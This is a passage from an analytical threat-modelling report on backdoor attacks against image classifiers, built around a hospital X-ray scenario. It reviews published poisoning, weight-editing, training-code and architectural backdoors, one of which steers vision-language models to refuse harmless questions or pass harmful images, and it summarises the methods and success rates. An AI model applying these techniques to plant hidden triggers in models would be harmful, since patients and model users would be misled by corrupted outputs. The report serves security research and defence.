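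The less informed attack did far better than the two that had the training data. A fully informed attacker could carry out the same attack, so the data may still be useful. But the result shows that a low success rate for one informed attack is weak evidence about what a less informed attacker could achieve with a better method.

In all these experiments, the altered images come from the same population as the images on which the trigger later has to work. Ma and colleagues designed the trigger on outside pictures but added it to images from the victim's own training set, and the attackers who hold one class also alter genuine training images. The hospital's attacker can alter only X-rays from other hospitals, so the altered images would come from a different population.

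### A private dataset topped up with public ones

In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues study the setting closest to the hospital's. They object that earlier studies assume single-source collection, in which the victim downloads one dataset and the attacker has already seen all of it. They instead describe many-source collection, in which the victim starts with a small private dataset, adds public data from several online sources, and trains on all of it. The attacker controls one or more of the public sources, can't see the private data, and knows only the names of the classes.

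They split this attacker's difficulties into three cases and tested each on ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-50 has about 60,000 larger images in 50 classes.

| Case | What the attacker has | A hospital equivalent | Altered images in the main tests (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
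| Number-constrained | A limited number of images, otherwise typical of the training data | A few hundred X-rays drawn at random from all 100,000 | 500 (1%), 750 (1.5%), 453 (0.7%) |
| Class-constrained | Images from only some classes, in the extreme case one | Only X-rays showing pneumonia | 1,000 (2%), 500 (1%), 1,296 (2%) |
| Domain-constrained | Images from only some sources, in the extreme case none like those the model will face | Only X-rays from other hospitals | 1,000 (2%), 1,000 (2%), 1,296 (2%) |

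Li and colleagues attacked three common convolutional networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, but did not use ResNet-18 for ImageNet-50. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. Two of their triggers require no knowledge of the data: the small patch from *BadNets* and Chen and colleagues' faint overlay of another picture.

In the number-constrained case, the attack success rate fell as the attacker altered fewer images. The drop came from the number of altered images rather than the attacker's limited knowledge, since someone who had seen all 50,000 images but altered the same 500 with the same patch would do no better. With enough altered images, the uninformed attacker's patch succeeded 87.8% of the time against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, and the overlay succeeded 82.5% of the time.

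Restricting the classes reduced the attacks' success more. The clearest figures come from a smaller test on aerial photographs, with 1,050 training images in 21 classes and 5% of the images altered. When the altered images came from every class, the patch succeeded 91.6% of the time and the overlay 79.8%. Those rates fell to 69.2% and 32.9% when the altered images all came from a single class other than the target. The number of altered images was the same, so the drops of 22 and 47 points came from the altered images' lack of variety.

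The rate also fell in the domain-constrained case as fewer of the altered images came from the victim's domain. Yet even when none did, the attack on CIFAR-10 consistently beat a dirty-label attack that used the same number of altered images, all from one class of the victim's training set. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because its images were more varied.

This favors the hospital's attacker, because public X-rays come from many hospitals and show many diseases. The attacker has variety and lacks only X-rays from the target hospital. But the experiments are a rough guide to the effect of that gap. In the ImageNet-50 test, the out-of-domain pictures came from ImageNet categories outside the 50 in ImageNet-50, so the altered images showed different subjects from the victim's. X-rays from two hospitals show the same organs and diseases but differ in scanner, exposure and patients.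 Studies that measure backdoors across that kind of distribution shift are better evidence.

### Why the attack weakens

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to entanglement, by which they mean that the model learns to respond to the trigger together with whatever else the altered images have in common, rather than to the trigger alone. If that other feature is missing when the attacker uses the trigger, the response is weaker.

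A toy sum shows how this could happen to the hospital's attacker. Suppose the model classifies an X-ray as "normal" when its score for that class reaches 2. Suppose also that all the altered images have a recognisable public-dataset style, perhaps a certain contrast and border. For a diseased chest, let

score = a × (1 if the trigger is present) + b × (1 if the public style is present).

Suppose training gives a = 1.2 and b = 1.0. A triggered public image scores 2.2, so the attack succeeds. A triggered hospital image lacks the public style and scores only 1.2, so the attack fails. The attacker can test only on public images, so to them the backdoor appears to work.

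The altered public images require only that a + b be at least 2, and a = 1.2 and b = 1.0 satisfy this as well as a = 2.0 and b = 0 would. For the attack to work on hospital patients, a alone must be at least 2. In this example, altering some private images too would help the attacker only by making the training data require this directly.

Three observations support the explanation. The patch and the overlay worked about equally well when the attacker could alter images of every kind. Under the constraints, the patch lost much less of its effectiveness than the overlay did. An overlay made from an ordinary photograph also looks more like the rest of an image, so it should be harder for the model to separate from it.

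Li and colleagues also compared attacks that altered the same number of CIFAR-10 images. Altering images of every class worked best, followed by altering images of one class other than the target. Altering only target-class images, with their correct labels, worked worst. Entanglement predicts this order. In the clean-label case, the model can already predict the label "frog" from the frog in the picture, so training gives it little incentive to learn the trigger.

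Their other evidence was a set of heat maps showing which parts of an image the model relied on. The maps differed a good deal between images with the same trigger, although a model that had learned only the trigger should rely on it every time.

This doesn't show how large b would be for a hospital. The sum leaves out the group's unaltered public images, which number 79,200 if the attacker alters 800. They have the same public style, and many of them show disease. A model that treated the style as strong evidence for "normal" would do badly on these images, so training should push b down, and a would have to rise to make up the difference. But a deep network doesn't have to add features up like this. It could learn to respond only when the trigger and the public style occur together, and the unaltered images wouldn't prevent that. The size of the loss therefore has to be measured in experiments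 on medical images.

### Using a general model to make up for missing data

Li and colleagues then tried to regain the effectiveness that the attack had lost under the constraints. They used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP can score how well each class name in a list fits an image. An attacker who knows the class names can therefore use it as a surrogate for the victim's classifier, without any of the victim's data.

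One method weakens the ordinary features of each altered image before adding the trigger. It changes the image slightly until CLIP scores every class name as about an equally good match. The victim's model can't learn much from the rest of the image, so it has to rely on the trigger. In the toy sum, this removes b from the altered images and pushes a up towards 2.

Another approach strengthens the trigger. Li and colleagues made one pattern that CLIP already associates with the target class, and another that CLIP recognises as the same thing in different images. In the number-constrained test against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, these succeeded 98.4% and 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the patch. Average clean accuracy was between 71.7% and 72.0% for every attack on CIFAR-100, but this comparison doesn't include a model without a backdoor.

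The aerial photographs are a harder test because they look unlike most of the pictures OpenAI used to train CLIP. Li and colleagues also tried a version of CLIP that others had adapted to satellite images.

| Trigger | Altered images from every class: no weakening | With CLIP | With the satellite version | Altered images from one class: no weakening | With CLIP | With the satellite version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
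| Patch | 91.6% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 83.7% |
| Overlay | 79.8% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 32.9% | 33.8% | 52.6% |
| Pattern tied to the target class | 86.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| Pattern consistent across images | 89.8% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 58.5% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

(Both patterns in the "no weakening" columns come from ordinary CLIP.)

Ordinary CLIP barely helped the patch or the overlay, and it made the patch slightly less effective when all the altered images came from one class. The satellite version helped every trigger. It also helped the attacker who had images from every class, so the fair comparison is between attackers who both use it. The disadvantage of having only one class then shrinks from 22 points to about 12 for the patch, and from 47 to 38 for the overlay. A specialised public model makes up for some of the missing data, but a substantial gap remained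 in this test.

For medical images, Li and colleagues suggest using MedCLIP, a similar model for medical pictures and text, instead of CLIP, but they did not test this. The aerial results make it plausible that a medical model would help the hospital's attacker more than CLIP, though they don't show by how much. Those results also concern missing classes, whereas the hospital's attacker is missing a source.

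The abstract's claim of "over 100% improvement" in some settings refers to relative gains. In the clean-label, one-class attack on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, weakening the ordinary features raised the success rate of the patch by 187% and that of the overlay by 150%. A 187% gain would raise a 10% success rate to about 29%, for example. Li and colleagues describe clean-label success as poor. Allowing larger changes to the images could raise it much further, but people would be more likely to notice them.

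### Choosing which images to alter

Nguyen and colleagues disagree about that weakest case, arguing that an attacker with only the target class does badly mainly because earlier studies picked at random which images to alter. A typical image of a healthy chest looks so much like the others that the model can learn its label without the mark. An unusual one, perhaps from a patient with a curved spine, is harder to learn from its ordinary features, so the model is more likely to use the mark.

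They tested this with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, altering 10% of the target class. The harder the altered images were to learn, the more often the attack succeeded. But ranking the images by difficulty required a model trained on all the classes, which their attacker doesn't have, so they instead used a general pretrained model to look for images unlike the rest of their class. For one CIFAR-10 class, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.50, so the pretrained model recovered part of the ranking that full access to the data would have given.

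This fits the entanglement account quite well. Li and colleagues artificially weaken the ordinary features of an image, while Nguyen and colleagues look for images in which those features are already weak. It also suggests caution about any measured loss from missing data, because the loss is specific to the attack tested, and a later attack may reduce it without the attacker learning anything new about the victim.

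### What carries over to model tampering

These studies all concern data poisoning, but some of their assumptions also fit an attacker who tampers with the model. A developer may combine private and public data whether the threat is in the images, the pretrained network or the training code. Like the poisoner, the supplier of a malicious pretrained network has to design and test the trigger on public images without knowing whether it will work on the hospital's patients.

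A tamperer need not alter any image in a public collection, so neither the 0.8% share nor the risk of a radiologist noticing a wrong label there limits the attack. The tamperer also doesn't have to choose between a weak clean-label attack and a conspicuous dirty-label one.

Poisoning also differs from tampering in that it links what the attacker can see to what the attacker can alter. Li and colleagues' one-class attacker can neither see nor alter the other classes. Their results don't separate the effects of these two limits, but the results for the patch suggest that the second one matters. The patch is the same whatever the attacker knows, so its fall from 91.6% to 69.2% must come from which images the attacker could alter. A tamperer may know just as little about the data without having that restriction.

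Malicious training code is the clearest example. It marks private X-rays that its author has never seen, so in the toy sum a has to reach 2 by itself. Someone who supplies a pretrained network can't mark those images. If every triggered example in the supplier's own training has the public style, the backdoor can become entangled with that style too, and later fine-tuning on hospital images may weaken it further. But the supplier controls the first stage of training and can make the response depend less on style, which a poisoner can influence only through the altered images. An attacker who edits the finished file can avoid entanglement with ordinary features by adding the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which responds to a valid signature whatever else the input contains.

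## The view that an attacker who can alter the model needs little or no data

A poisoner needs images because altered training examples are their only way to change the model. An attacker who can rewrite the model's weights or training code can insert the backdoor directly, and so may have no use for the hospital group's 80,000 public X-rays. If so, an attacker who has only the public data hardly needs separate study.

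An attacker would normally use data to check that the altered model still handles ordinary images and to find a trigger to which it responds strongly, but there are substitutes for both. The attacker can try to keep the altered model's answers on ordinary images close to the original model's. The attacker can also choose the trigger first and then build the part of the model that recognises it.

### Editing the weights directly

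Most early research on backdoors relied on some form of poisoning. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) instead changed the weights of a trained network by hand. Their attack exploits the many units that contribute almost nothing to the network's output. The attacker takes some of these units, strengthens their response to the trigger, and connects them to the target class. On ordinary images these units stay nearly inactive, and the network classifies the images much as before.

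Hong and colleagues tested their handcrafted attack on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and the faces of public figures, using four network architectures. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. These figures exclude some combinations of network and trigger, either because the trigger didn't suit the images or because both the handcrafted attack and ordinary poisoning failed.

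The attacker must know the architecture and every weight, but needs only 50 to 250 images. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. Hong and colleagues say that the attacker doesn't need the training data and could collect similar images from the internet. In their experiments, however, the images came from the same datasets as the victim's, so the results don't show that images from another source would work. The hospital's attacker has 80,000 images, but they all come from other hospitals.

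*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack by Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) does not need even those few images. The attack adjusts one unit in each layer to amplify a particular trigger that ordinary images are unlikely to set off. Like the handcrafted attack, it applies to fully connected and convolutional networks.

### Training on stand-in data

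An attacker can also continue a model's training on other data. In *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a face recognition model and fine-tunes it on photographs of Alice, an unregistered person, until it identifies her as Candy, a registered user. Fine-tuning on Alice alone would soon make the model identify everyone as Candy. To prevent this, the attacker penalises the altered model when its outputs differ from the original's and discourages changes to the most important weights.

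The targets were models for classifying objects, faces and handwritten digits, with accuracies of 63.1%, 82.2% and 98.7% on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues did not expect very high success rates, because the model has no fixed pattern to memorise. They counted the attack as complete if the model misclassified new images of the attacker's chosen kind about as often as it classified ordinary images correctly, which for the object model meant a success rate of only about 63%.

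When Wang and colleagues gave the attacker additional face photographs, both the success rate and the clean accuracy improved. Extra images barely helped against the object model, which they attributed to a poor match between those images and the training data. So an attacker who can do without data may still do better with it, if it is similar enough. The extra faces came from the same collection as the victim's training images, and public X-rays may be a worse match for a hospital's private ones. The attacker can also make stand-in images from the model itself, by adjusting a blank or random image until the model confidently assigns it to a class. These images look little like the training photographs, but they also improved the attack on faces.

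Stand-in data can be even less related to the victim's task. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that identify a radio transmitter by tiny manufacturing flaws that show up in its signal. A pretrained model turns each signal into a list of numbers, and the victim trains a classifier on those lists. The attacker has the clean pretrained model and some unlabelled signals from other devices and conditions, but none of the victim's data or labels. The attacker retrains the model to give its usual output for ordinary signals and a fixed, unusual output for signals that carry a trigger.

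Across five datasets of Wi-Fi and LoRa signals, the victim's classifier misclassified 73% to 99% of triggered signals. Its accuracy on clean signals mostly fell by less than 1 percentage point, and by about 5 at worst. The attack mostly still worked when the victim fine-tuned part of the pretrained model on clean data.

These rates count any wrong answer, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates elsewhere in this report. With ten devices, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues could not choose the wrong answer because they didn't know which devices the victim would register. They planted eight triggers, hoping to reach different devices, and 25% to 100% of the triggers did, depending on the model and dataset. Such an attacker could make the classifier unreliable for the hospital group, but the insurance applicant needs it to answer "normal". One of several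 triggers might happen to produce that answer, but the attacker would have to find out which.

### Altering the training code

Developers often make their training images more varied by applying random changes such as flips and crops, a practice called data augmentation. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) points out that developers commonly take the code for this from open-source projects and run it without inspecting it. Since the code is meant to change images, an attacker can use it to add triggers to a clean dataset. The paper presents three such attacks and finds, on common image benchmarks, that they can plant a backdoor in an arbitrary model.

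*Flareon* (2022) also hides its attack in the augmentation code. Its motion-based triggers shift parts of the image slightly. Unlike Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, which alters the loss computation, Flareon changes neither the loss nor the labels. It assumes no knowledge of the victim's data, architecture or training settings. The paper calls the backdoor "any2any" because the attacker can make the model misclassify images from any class as any other.

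Keeping the labels correct weakens a poisoning attack, but probably less so here, because malicious code can alter images, including private ones, throughout training.

### Building the backdoor into the structure

A backdoor built into a network's structure doesn't depend on the weights the network learns. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* compares such a backdoor with two that are stored in the weights, one made with the *BadNets* method and the other with a method from Hong and colleagues. The attacker plants each backdoor in a network that recognizes everyday objects, and all three succeed more than 90% of the time. The defender then resets every weight and trains the network on photographs of faces.

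Both of the backdoors in the weights disappeared, but the architectural one survived. Its trigger cut the new model's accuracy about eightfold, to chance, and made it classify every face as Will Smith. Accuracy without the trigger also fell modestly. The attacker had trained only on everyday objects, and so presumably could not have picked Will Smith in advance. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a stronger result for another structural attack, which had a 96.2% success rate after the model was fully reset and retrained on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 2% for a *BadNets* backdoor.

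An attacker can also add a malicious component to a network that someone else has already trained, but the victim has to accept the changed model. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) presents one such design, which doesn't rely on the original weights and, according to the paper, fits any architecture.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea to models that handle images and text together. Such a model converts its input into a series of internal representations, each a long list of numbers. The attacker adds a component that changes one of them:

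new representation = old representation + s × T(x)

T(x) is 1 if the input x contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise, so the component has no effect on inputs without one. The list of numbers s pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. To find s, the attacker compares the model's average representation of examples that show this behaviour with its average for examples that don't. A few dozen examples of each kind were enough, and none had to come from the victim.

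The trigger made the models Qwen3-VL and LLaVA refuse 98.7% to 100% of harmless questions. In another test, it made them call every harmful image in two collections harmless, although the attacker's examples came from only one collection. Clean accuracy did not change. Results were more mixed for image generators. When Briglia and colleagues tried to make ordinary captions produce violent pictures, the share of violent pictures rose by 27 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 91 in FLUX-1.

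Ordinary fine-tuning can't change how the added component recognises the trigger, because that part has no trainable parameters. The effect of s is less certain to survive, because it depends on how the later layers process the representation, and fine-tuning can alter those layers. The hospital group's classifier takes images, not text, so the attack would need a different kind of trigger there.

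Someone who read the model's code could in principle find the addition. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the relevant file for each of two models. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version for one model and 10 did for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning, one person found one of the two backdoors. The sample is small and the second review lasted only five minutes, but the participants were given the relevant file, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which file to read.

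### Using the victim's own fine-tuning

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning switches on, although developers often regard fine-tuning on clean data as a way to weaken backdoors. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied many-source collection.) The attacker supplies a pretrained model without knowing what data the victim will use to fine-tune it. Different datasets tend to change a model's weights in partly similar ways, so the attacker simulates the fine-tuning on public images and chooses starting weights from which the victim's fine-tuning should activate the backdoor.

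In the most demanding test, the attacker had only ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and the victim fine-tuned the model on one of five other datasets. Before fine-tuning, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. Afterwards, it worked more often than three older backdoors did after the same fine-tuning.

| Victim's images | *BadNets* patch after fine-tuning | Overlay after fine-tuning | BadCLIP, a recent attack on CLIP, after fine-tuning | Dormant Backdoor before fine-tuning | Dormant Backdoor after fine-tuning |
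|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech101) | 4.5% | 28.7% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers | 20.6% | 32.9% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food | 40.2% | 44.8% | 89.6% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Pets | 57.0% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 63.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Clean accuracy was at most 1.8 points lower than that of an untampered model. This is probably the best evidence that a tamperer does not need the victim's data to choose which wrong answer the model gives.

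Li, Wang and colleagues say that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the task, but its target was always the first class of the victim's dataset, so the attacker has to know or guess one class that the victim will use. That would be easy at a hospital, where "normal" is an obvious guess. A greater difficulty is that the victims' datasets, like ImageNet, were all ordinary photographs, which look nothing like chest X-rays. By default the victims also fine-tuned on only 16 images per class, far fewer than the hospital group would use.

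Li, Wang and colleagues also varied the victim's fine-tuning method and settings, and the attack success rate stayed at 94% or above. However, the results for the default setup are identical to those from an easier test on Caltech101, in which the attacker had images from half the classes. The 94% therefore seems to apply to an attacker who has some related data, so it doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker knows neither the fine-tuning settings nor any of the dataset.

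### A few samples, and medical images

Of these tampering studies, the one by Eggen and colleagues comes closest to the case of an attacker with partial data, and it is the only one to use medical images. The attacker is a firm that trains a model for a client, as in the first *BadNets* scenario, and it knows the architecture and controls the training. It often has the client's full dataset too, but Eggen and colleagues say a small set of images from one class is enough if they resemble the training data.

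Before it picks a class, an image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. After training, images of different classes lie in different regions. Eggen and colleagues find the direction that leads from a source class to the target class, which they call ν, and keep only its largest entries. They then stretch the weights near the end of the network along ν, much as Goldwasser and colleagues stretch random weights along a secret direction. If the weights were independent with variance σ², the stretch would change their covariance, a table of how the weights vary together, from σ²I to

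σ²I + θ ν νᵀ

where θ is the strength of the stretch. Trained weights are not independent, so this is only an approximation. The trigger is a pattern designed to move images of the source class along ν, and the stretched weights amplify the movement until the model's answer changes. The finished file has the original architecture and differs from the clean one only in its output layer.

They tested a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a vision transformer, ViT, on CIFAR-10 and three medical collections: blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Each figure is an average over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 90% to 95% of the time and cost 1 to 5 points of clean accuracy. These were the medical results:

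| Model | Images | Source → target | Triggered images sent to the target by the clean model | By the backdoored model | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Blood | Basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet18 | Blood | Erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| ResNet18 | Skin | Mole → vascular lesion | 89% | 95% | 77% | 71% |
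| ResNet18 | Skin | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 57% | 98% | 77% | 73% |
| ResNet18 | Tissue | Background → debris | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| ResNet18 | Tissue | Lymphocytes → debris | 27% | 88% | 93% | 87% |
| ViT | Blood | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| ViT | Blood | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| ViT | Skin | Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | 88% | 99% | 75% | 76% |
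| ViT | Skin | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 52% | 97% | 75% | 76% |
| ViT | Tissue | Fat → background | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| ViT | Tissue | Lymphocytes → debris | 28% | 87% | 94% | 91% |

With the trigger, both backdoored models classified nearly every melanoma as a dermatofibroma. This is the most alarming result because a dermatofibroma is a harmless growth.

Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible. That is fair for the vision transformer, which lost at most 3 points, but ResNet18 lost 9 points in one of the tissue tests, which a client might well notice. The trigger also fooled the clean models quite often, since they contain similar directions. Over all 16 tests, including CIFAR-10, tampering raised the trigger's success rate by 4 to 89 points over its rate on the clean models, with a median of 41. For fat and background, tampering added almost nothing.

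Each success rate covers a single source class, but the attacker targeting the hospital wants the model to classify every image of a diseased chest as "normal". That might require several directions and several triggers.

Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoor by removing weights, limiting their size or adding noise to them. The attack's success rate stayed above 70% in 42 of 48 tests and fell as low as 35% in the other six. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a client with no clean model for comparison has no practical way to detect the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof requires a random direction, whereas ν depends on the classes.

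The minimum amount of data the attack needs is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions samples from a single class, but the method compares images from the source and target classes to find ν, then uses up to 500 source images to design the trigger. All these images came from the same collections as the client's data. So the study shows that a partial sample of medical images can be enough for an attacker who trains the model, but it doesn't test an attacker whose images come from other hospitals.

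### What each attacker has to know

| Attack | Data the attacker uses | Architecture | Victim's training settings | Point of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 50–250 images like the victim's | Known, with all weights | Not needed | A trained model file |
| Wang and colleagues | Images the attacker wants misclassified; similar extra images can help | Known, with all weights | Not needed | A trained model file |
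| Zhao and colleagues | Unlabelled signals from other devices | Known for the pretrained model, not for the victim's classifier | Unknown | The pretrained model |
| *Flareon* | None | Unknown | Unknown | The training code |
| *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* | None from the victim's task | Known, because the attacker designs it | Unknown | The model's structure |
| Briglia and colleagues | A few dozen examples of each kind, none from the victim | Known | Unknown | The model's structure |
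| Li, Wang and colleagues | Public photographs | Known for the pretrained model | Unknown | The pretrained model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Samples from two classes, like the victim's | Known | Known | Outsourced training |

Only Flareon's attacker lacks all three kinds of knowledge, but the attack requires the developer to run the attacker's code during training. Since that code also handles the private images, the 80,000 public X-rays would be useful to this attacker mainly for checking in advance that a trigger works on such images.

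Attackers who supply a model have no such access to the private images, and the case that they need no data is weaker. Without data from the victim's task, Zhao and colleagues could cause errors but not choose them in advance, and the same was probably true of the attack that made a model identify every face as Will Smith. Hong and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues could choose the model's output, but they used images from the victim's own distribution. Dormant Backdoor could also do this with only public photographs, but only against victims who used photographs too. A supplier who wants the hospital group's classifier to output "normal" might therefore still do better with public X-rays than with none.

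## How often developers mix public and private data, in general and in medicine

The public-data attacker exists only where a developer trains on both public and private data. If the hospital group used only its own patients' X-rays, an outsider would have none of the training data. An outsider could have all of it if the group used only public X-rays, and would lack only the architecture and the training settings. How much this attacker matters therefore depends partly on how many developers mix the two.

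*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners in industry and found that few relied mainly on public data, which gives sceptics some support.

### What practitioners said about their data

Grosse and colleagues recruited the participants between April and July 2023 through social media, LinkedIn and online communities. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and 201 people answered every question. Each participant described a single project and could give an educated guess about its data. About three quarters worked for organisations headquartered in Europe or North America, just over half had models in production, and 15.5% worked in healthcare.

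In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that anyone could. But an attacker doesn't need access to a company's finished dataset if part of it came from a website where the attacker can alter images before the company collects them. Grosse and colleagues therefore also asked what share of the training data came from public sources.

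| Share of training data from public sources | Share of the 271 participants |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Some, but less than 10% | 20.4% |
| 10% to 50% | about 11% (what remains after the other rows) |
| More than 50%, or unknown | 18% |
| No answer | 20.7% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research on poisoning overestimates what an attacker can do. They compare their participants' answers with 32 published studies of backdoor attacks, 20 of which altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Half of the participants had less than 10% public data or none, so an attacker who could reach only the public part could not alter at least 10% of their data. For the other participants, the public share is the most such an attacker could alter, and the attacker is unlikely to be able to alter every public example.

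But the 18% is the share of developers who might use mostly public data, not the share who mix public and private data. Developers who used some public data, or didn't know how much they used, make up 49% of the sample and 62% of those who answered.

The participants who said that outsiders had no access to their training data more closely resemble the public-data attacker's victims. Of these, 47.1% used no public data, 32.2% drew between 1% and 75% of their data from public sources, and 10% drew more than 75%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 121 people, in which 10% is about 12 people. About two in five of these developers therefore had closed datasets that an outsider could at least partly reconstruct, although some of those above 75% may have used only public data. The hospital group, with 80% public images, would be among the 10%, which makes it unusual by this measure.

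When only a small part of the training data is public, the developer's protection depends on whether a backdoor requires a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. If 5% of a set of 100,000 images is public, an attacker cannot alter 10% of the set, but one who needs to alter only 250 images has 5,000 to choose from. By one of Grosse and colleagues' counts, an attack that requires access to at least 5% of the training data could apply to 40.6% of the participants' models.

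The survey probably also undercounts mixing. Grosse and colleagues asked about "your training data", and 48.1% of participants said that they fine-tune models from third parties. Someone who fine-tunes a pretrained network on private images could truthfully answer that none of their training data is public, even if the network's maker used only public images. Participants also might not have counted commercial data as public, although an attacker can buy any dataset that is for sale to everyone.

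The answer options, as printed, also jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", leaving no option for a developer whose data was 20% public. Grosse and colleagues report that public shares of 10% to 30%, the range most backdoor papers studied, were the least common in practice, but the missing option may be part of the reason.

The results also date from 2023, and Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 points. They expect developers who now use a lot of public data to use less as attacks or quality problems occur. Companies with more mature AI projects and people with more AI experience already tended to use less public data, but both correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.23).

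### What the survey implies for model tampering

The share of training data that is public mainly affects what an attacker who tampers with the model can learn about the data and whether they can test a trigger on similar images. Their opportunity to tamper depends on the models and software that developers take from others. The survey gives sceptics less support on this point, since only 24.3% of participants said they used no third-party models, and 88.8% used open-source code.

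To use a backdoor, someone must also put the trigger into an input. In the survey, 39.5% of participants said that outsiders could query their model, and only 4.7% said that outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs. These figures may understate the risk at a hospital, because the insurance applicant has no account on the hospital's system but still supplies an input by having an X-ray taken.

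### Why medical data is scarce

The claim that developers commonly mix public and private data is more plausible in medicine than in most fields, because medical data is hard to get, partly due to privacy law. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) explains that US rules (HIPAA) let institutions use patient records for research under conditions such as ethical approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements. The European Union's GDPR gives medical data stronger protection as a special category.

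Medical labels are also expensive, because labeling a chest X-ray takes a radiologist, while almost anyone can label a photograph of a frog. Across all industries in the practitioner survey, 37.8% of participants worked with an expert in the subject of their data, and another 4% wanted to but had not found one.

The shortage is worse for rare diseases. If a disease appears in one chest X-ray in 10,000, the hospital group's own 20,000 images contain about two examples, which is too few to train or test a classifier for it. Adding the 80,000 public images would raise the expected number to ten.

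The records are also scattered. Abtahi and colleagues describe training data that comes from hundreds of hospitals, clinics, imaging centres and laboratories. Images vary from place to place, and Chang, Liu and colleagues, in *SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research*, list differences in scanner hardware, resolution, digitisation and patients' anatomy. So a hospital gains less from downloading 80,000 X-rays than it would from having 80,000 more of its own.

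### How developers make up for the shortage

One response is to pool public and local images in a single training set, as the hospital group does. Another is to fine-tune someone else's pretrained model on local records. Smith and Ingram (2025) say in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because data is so expensive to collect and label. They give no figures, and their claim seems too sweeping, since "none" was the most common answer about public data in the practitioner survey.

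Developers can also use less carefully labelled data. Chang and colleagues say that many medical models rely on unpaired or loosely matched images and text because labelled clinical data is scarce. Their example is MedCLIP, which Li, Sun and colleagues suggested as a surrogate for attackers. Outsiders have a reason to study such models because the shortage of labelled data leads hospitals to use them.

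Which training data an attacker can get depends on whether the developer pools public and private data or uses them in separate stages. If the hospital group pools its images with public ones, an outsider can hold 80% of the final classifier's training set. If the group instead downloads a model pretrained on public images and fine-tunes it on private ones, the outsider may be able to obtain all of the pretraining data but none of the fine-tuning data.

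Hospitals can also train a model together without exchanging records, which is called federated learning. Each hospital sends the others only changes to the model's weights and can't inspect what its partners trained on. Like the public-data attacker, a dishonest partner would know only part of the data, but it could directly change the model during training and would usually know its architecture.

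Some "public" collections of medical images restrict who can download them. Anyone can download ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, but the hosts of MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, release it only to people who complete a course on research ethics and sign a data-use agreement. These conditions discourage casual attackers and leave a record of who obtained the data. They probably wouldn't stop an attacker who has a research post or gets a copy from somebody else.

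### How strong the evidence is for medicine

These pressures make mixing likely in medicine, but they don't show how common it is. About 42 of Grosse and colleagues' participants worked in healthcare, and the paper doesn't report their answers separately. Even if it did, the margin of error for such a small group would be about 15 percentage points.

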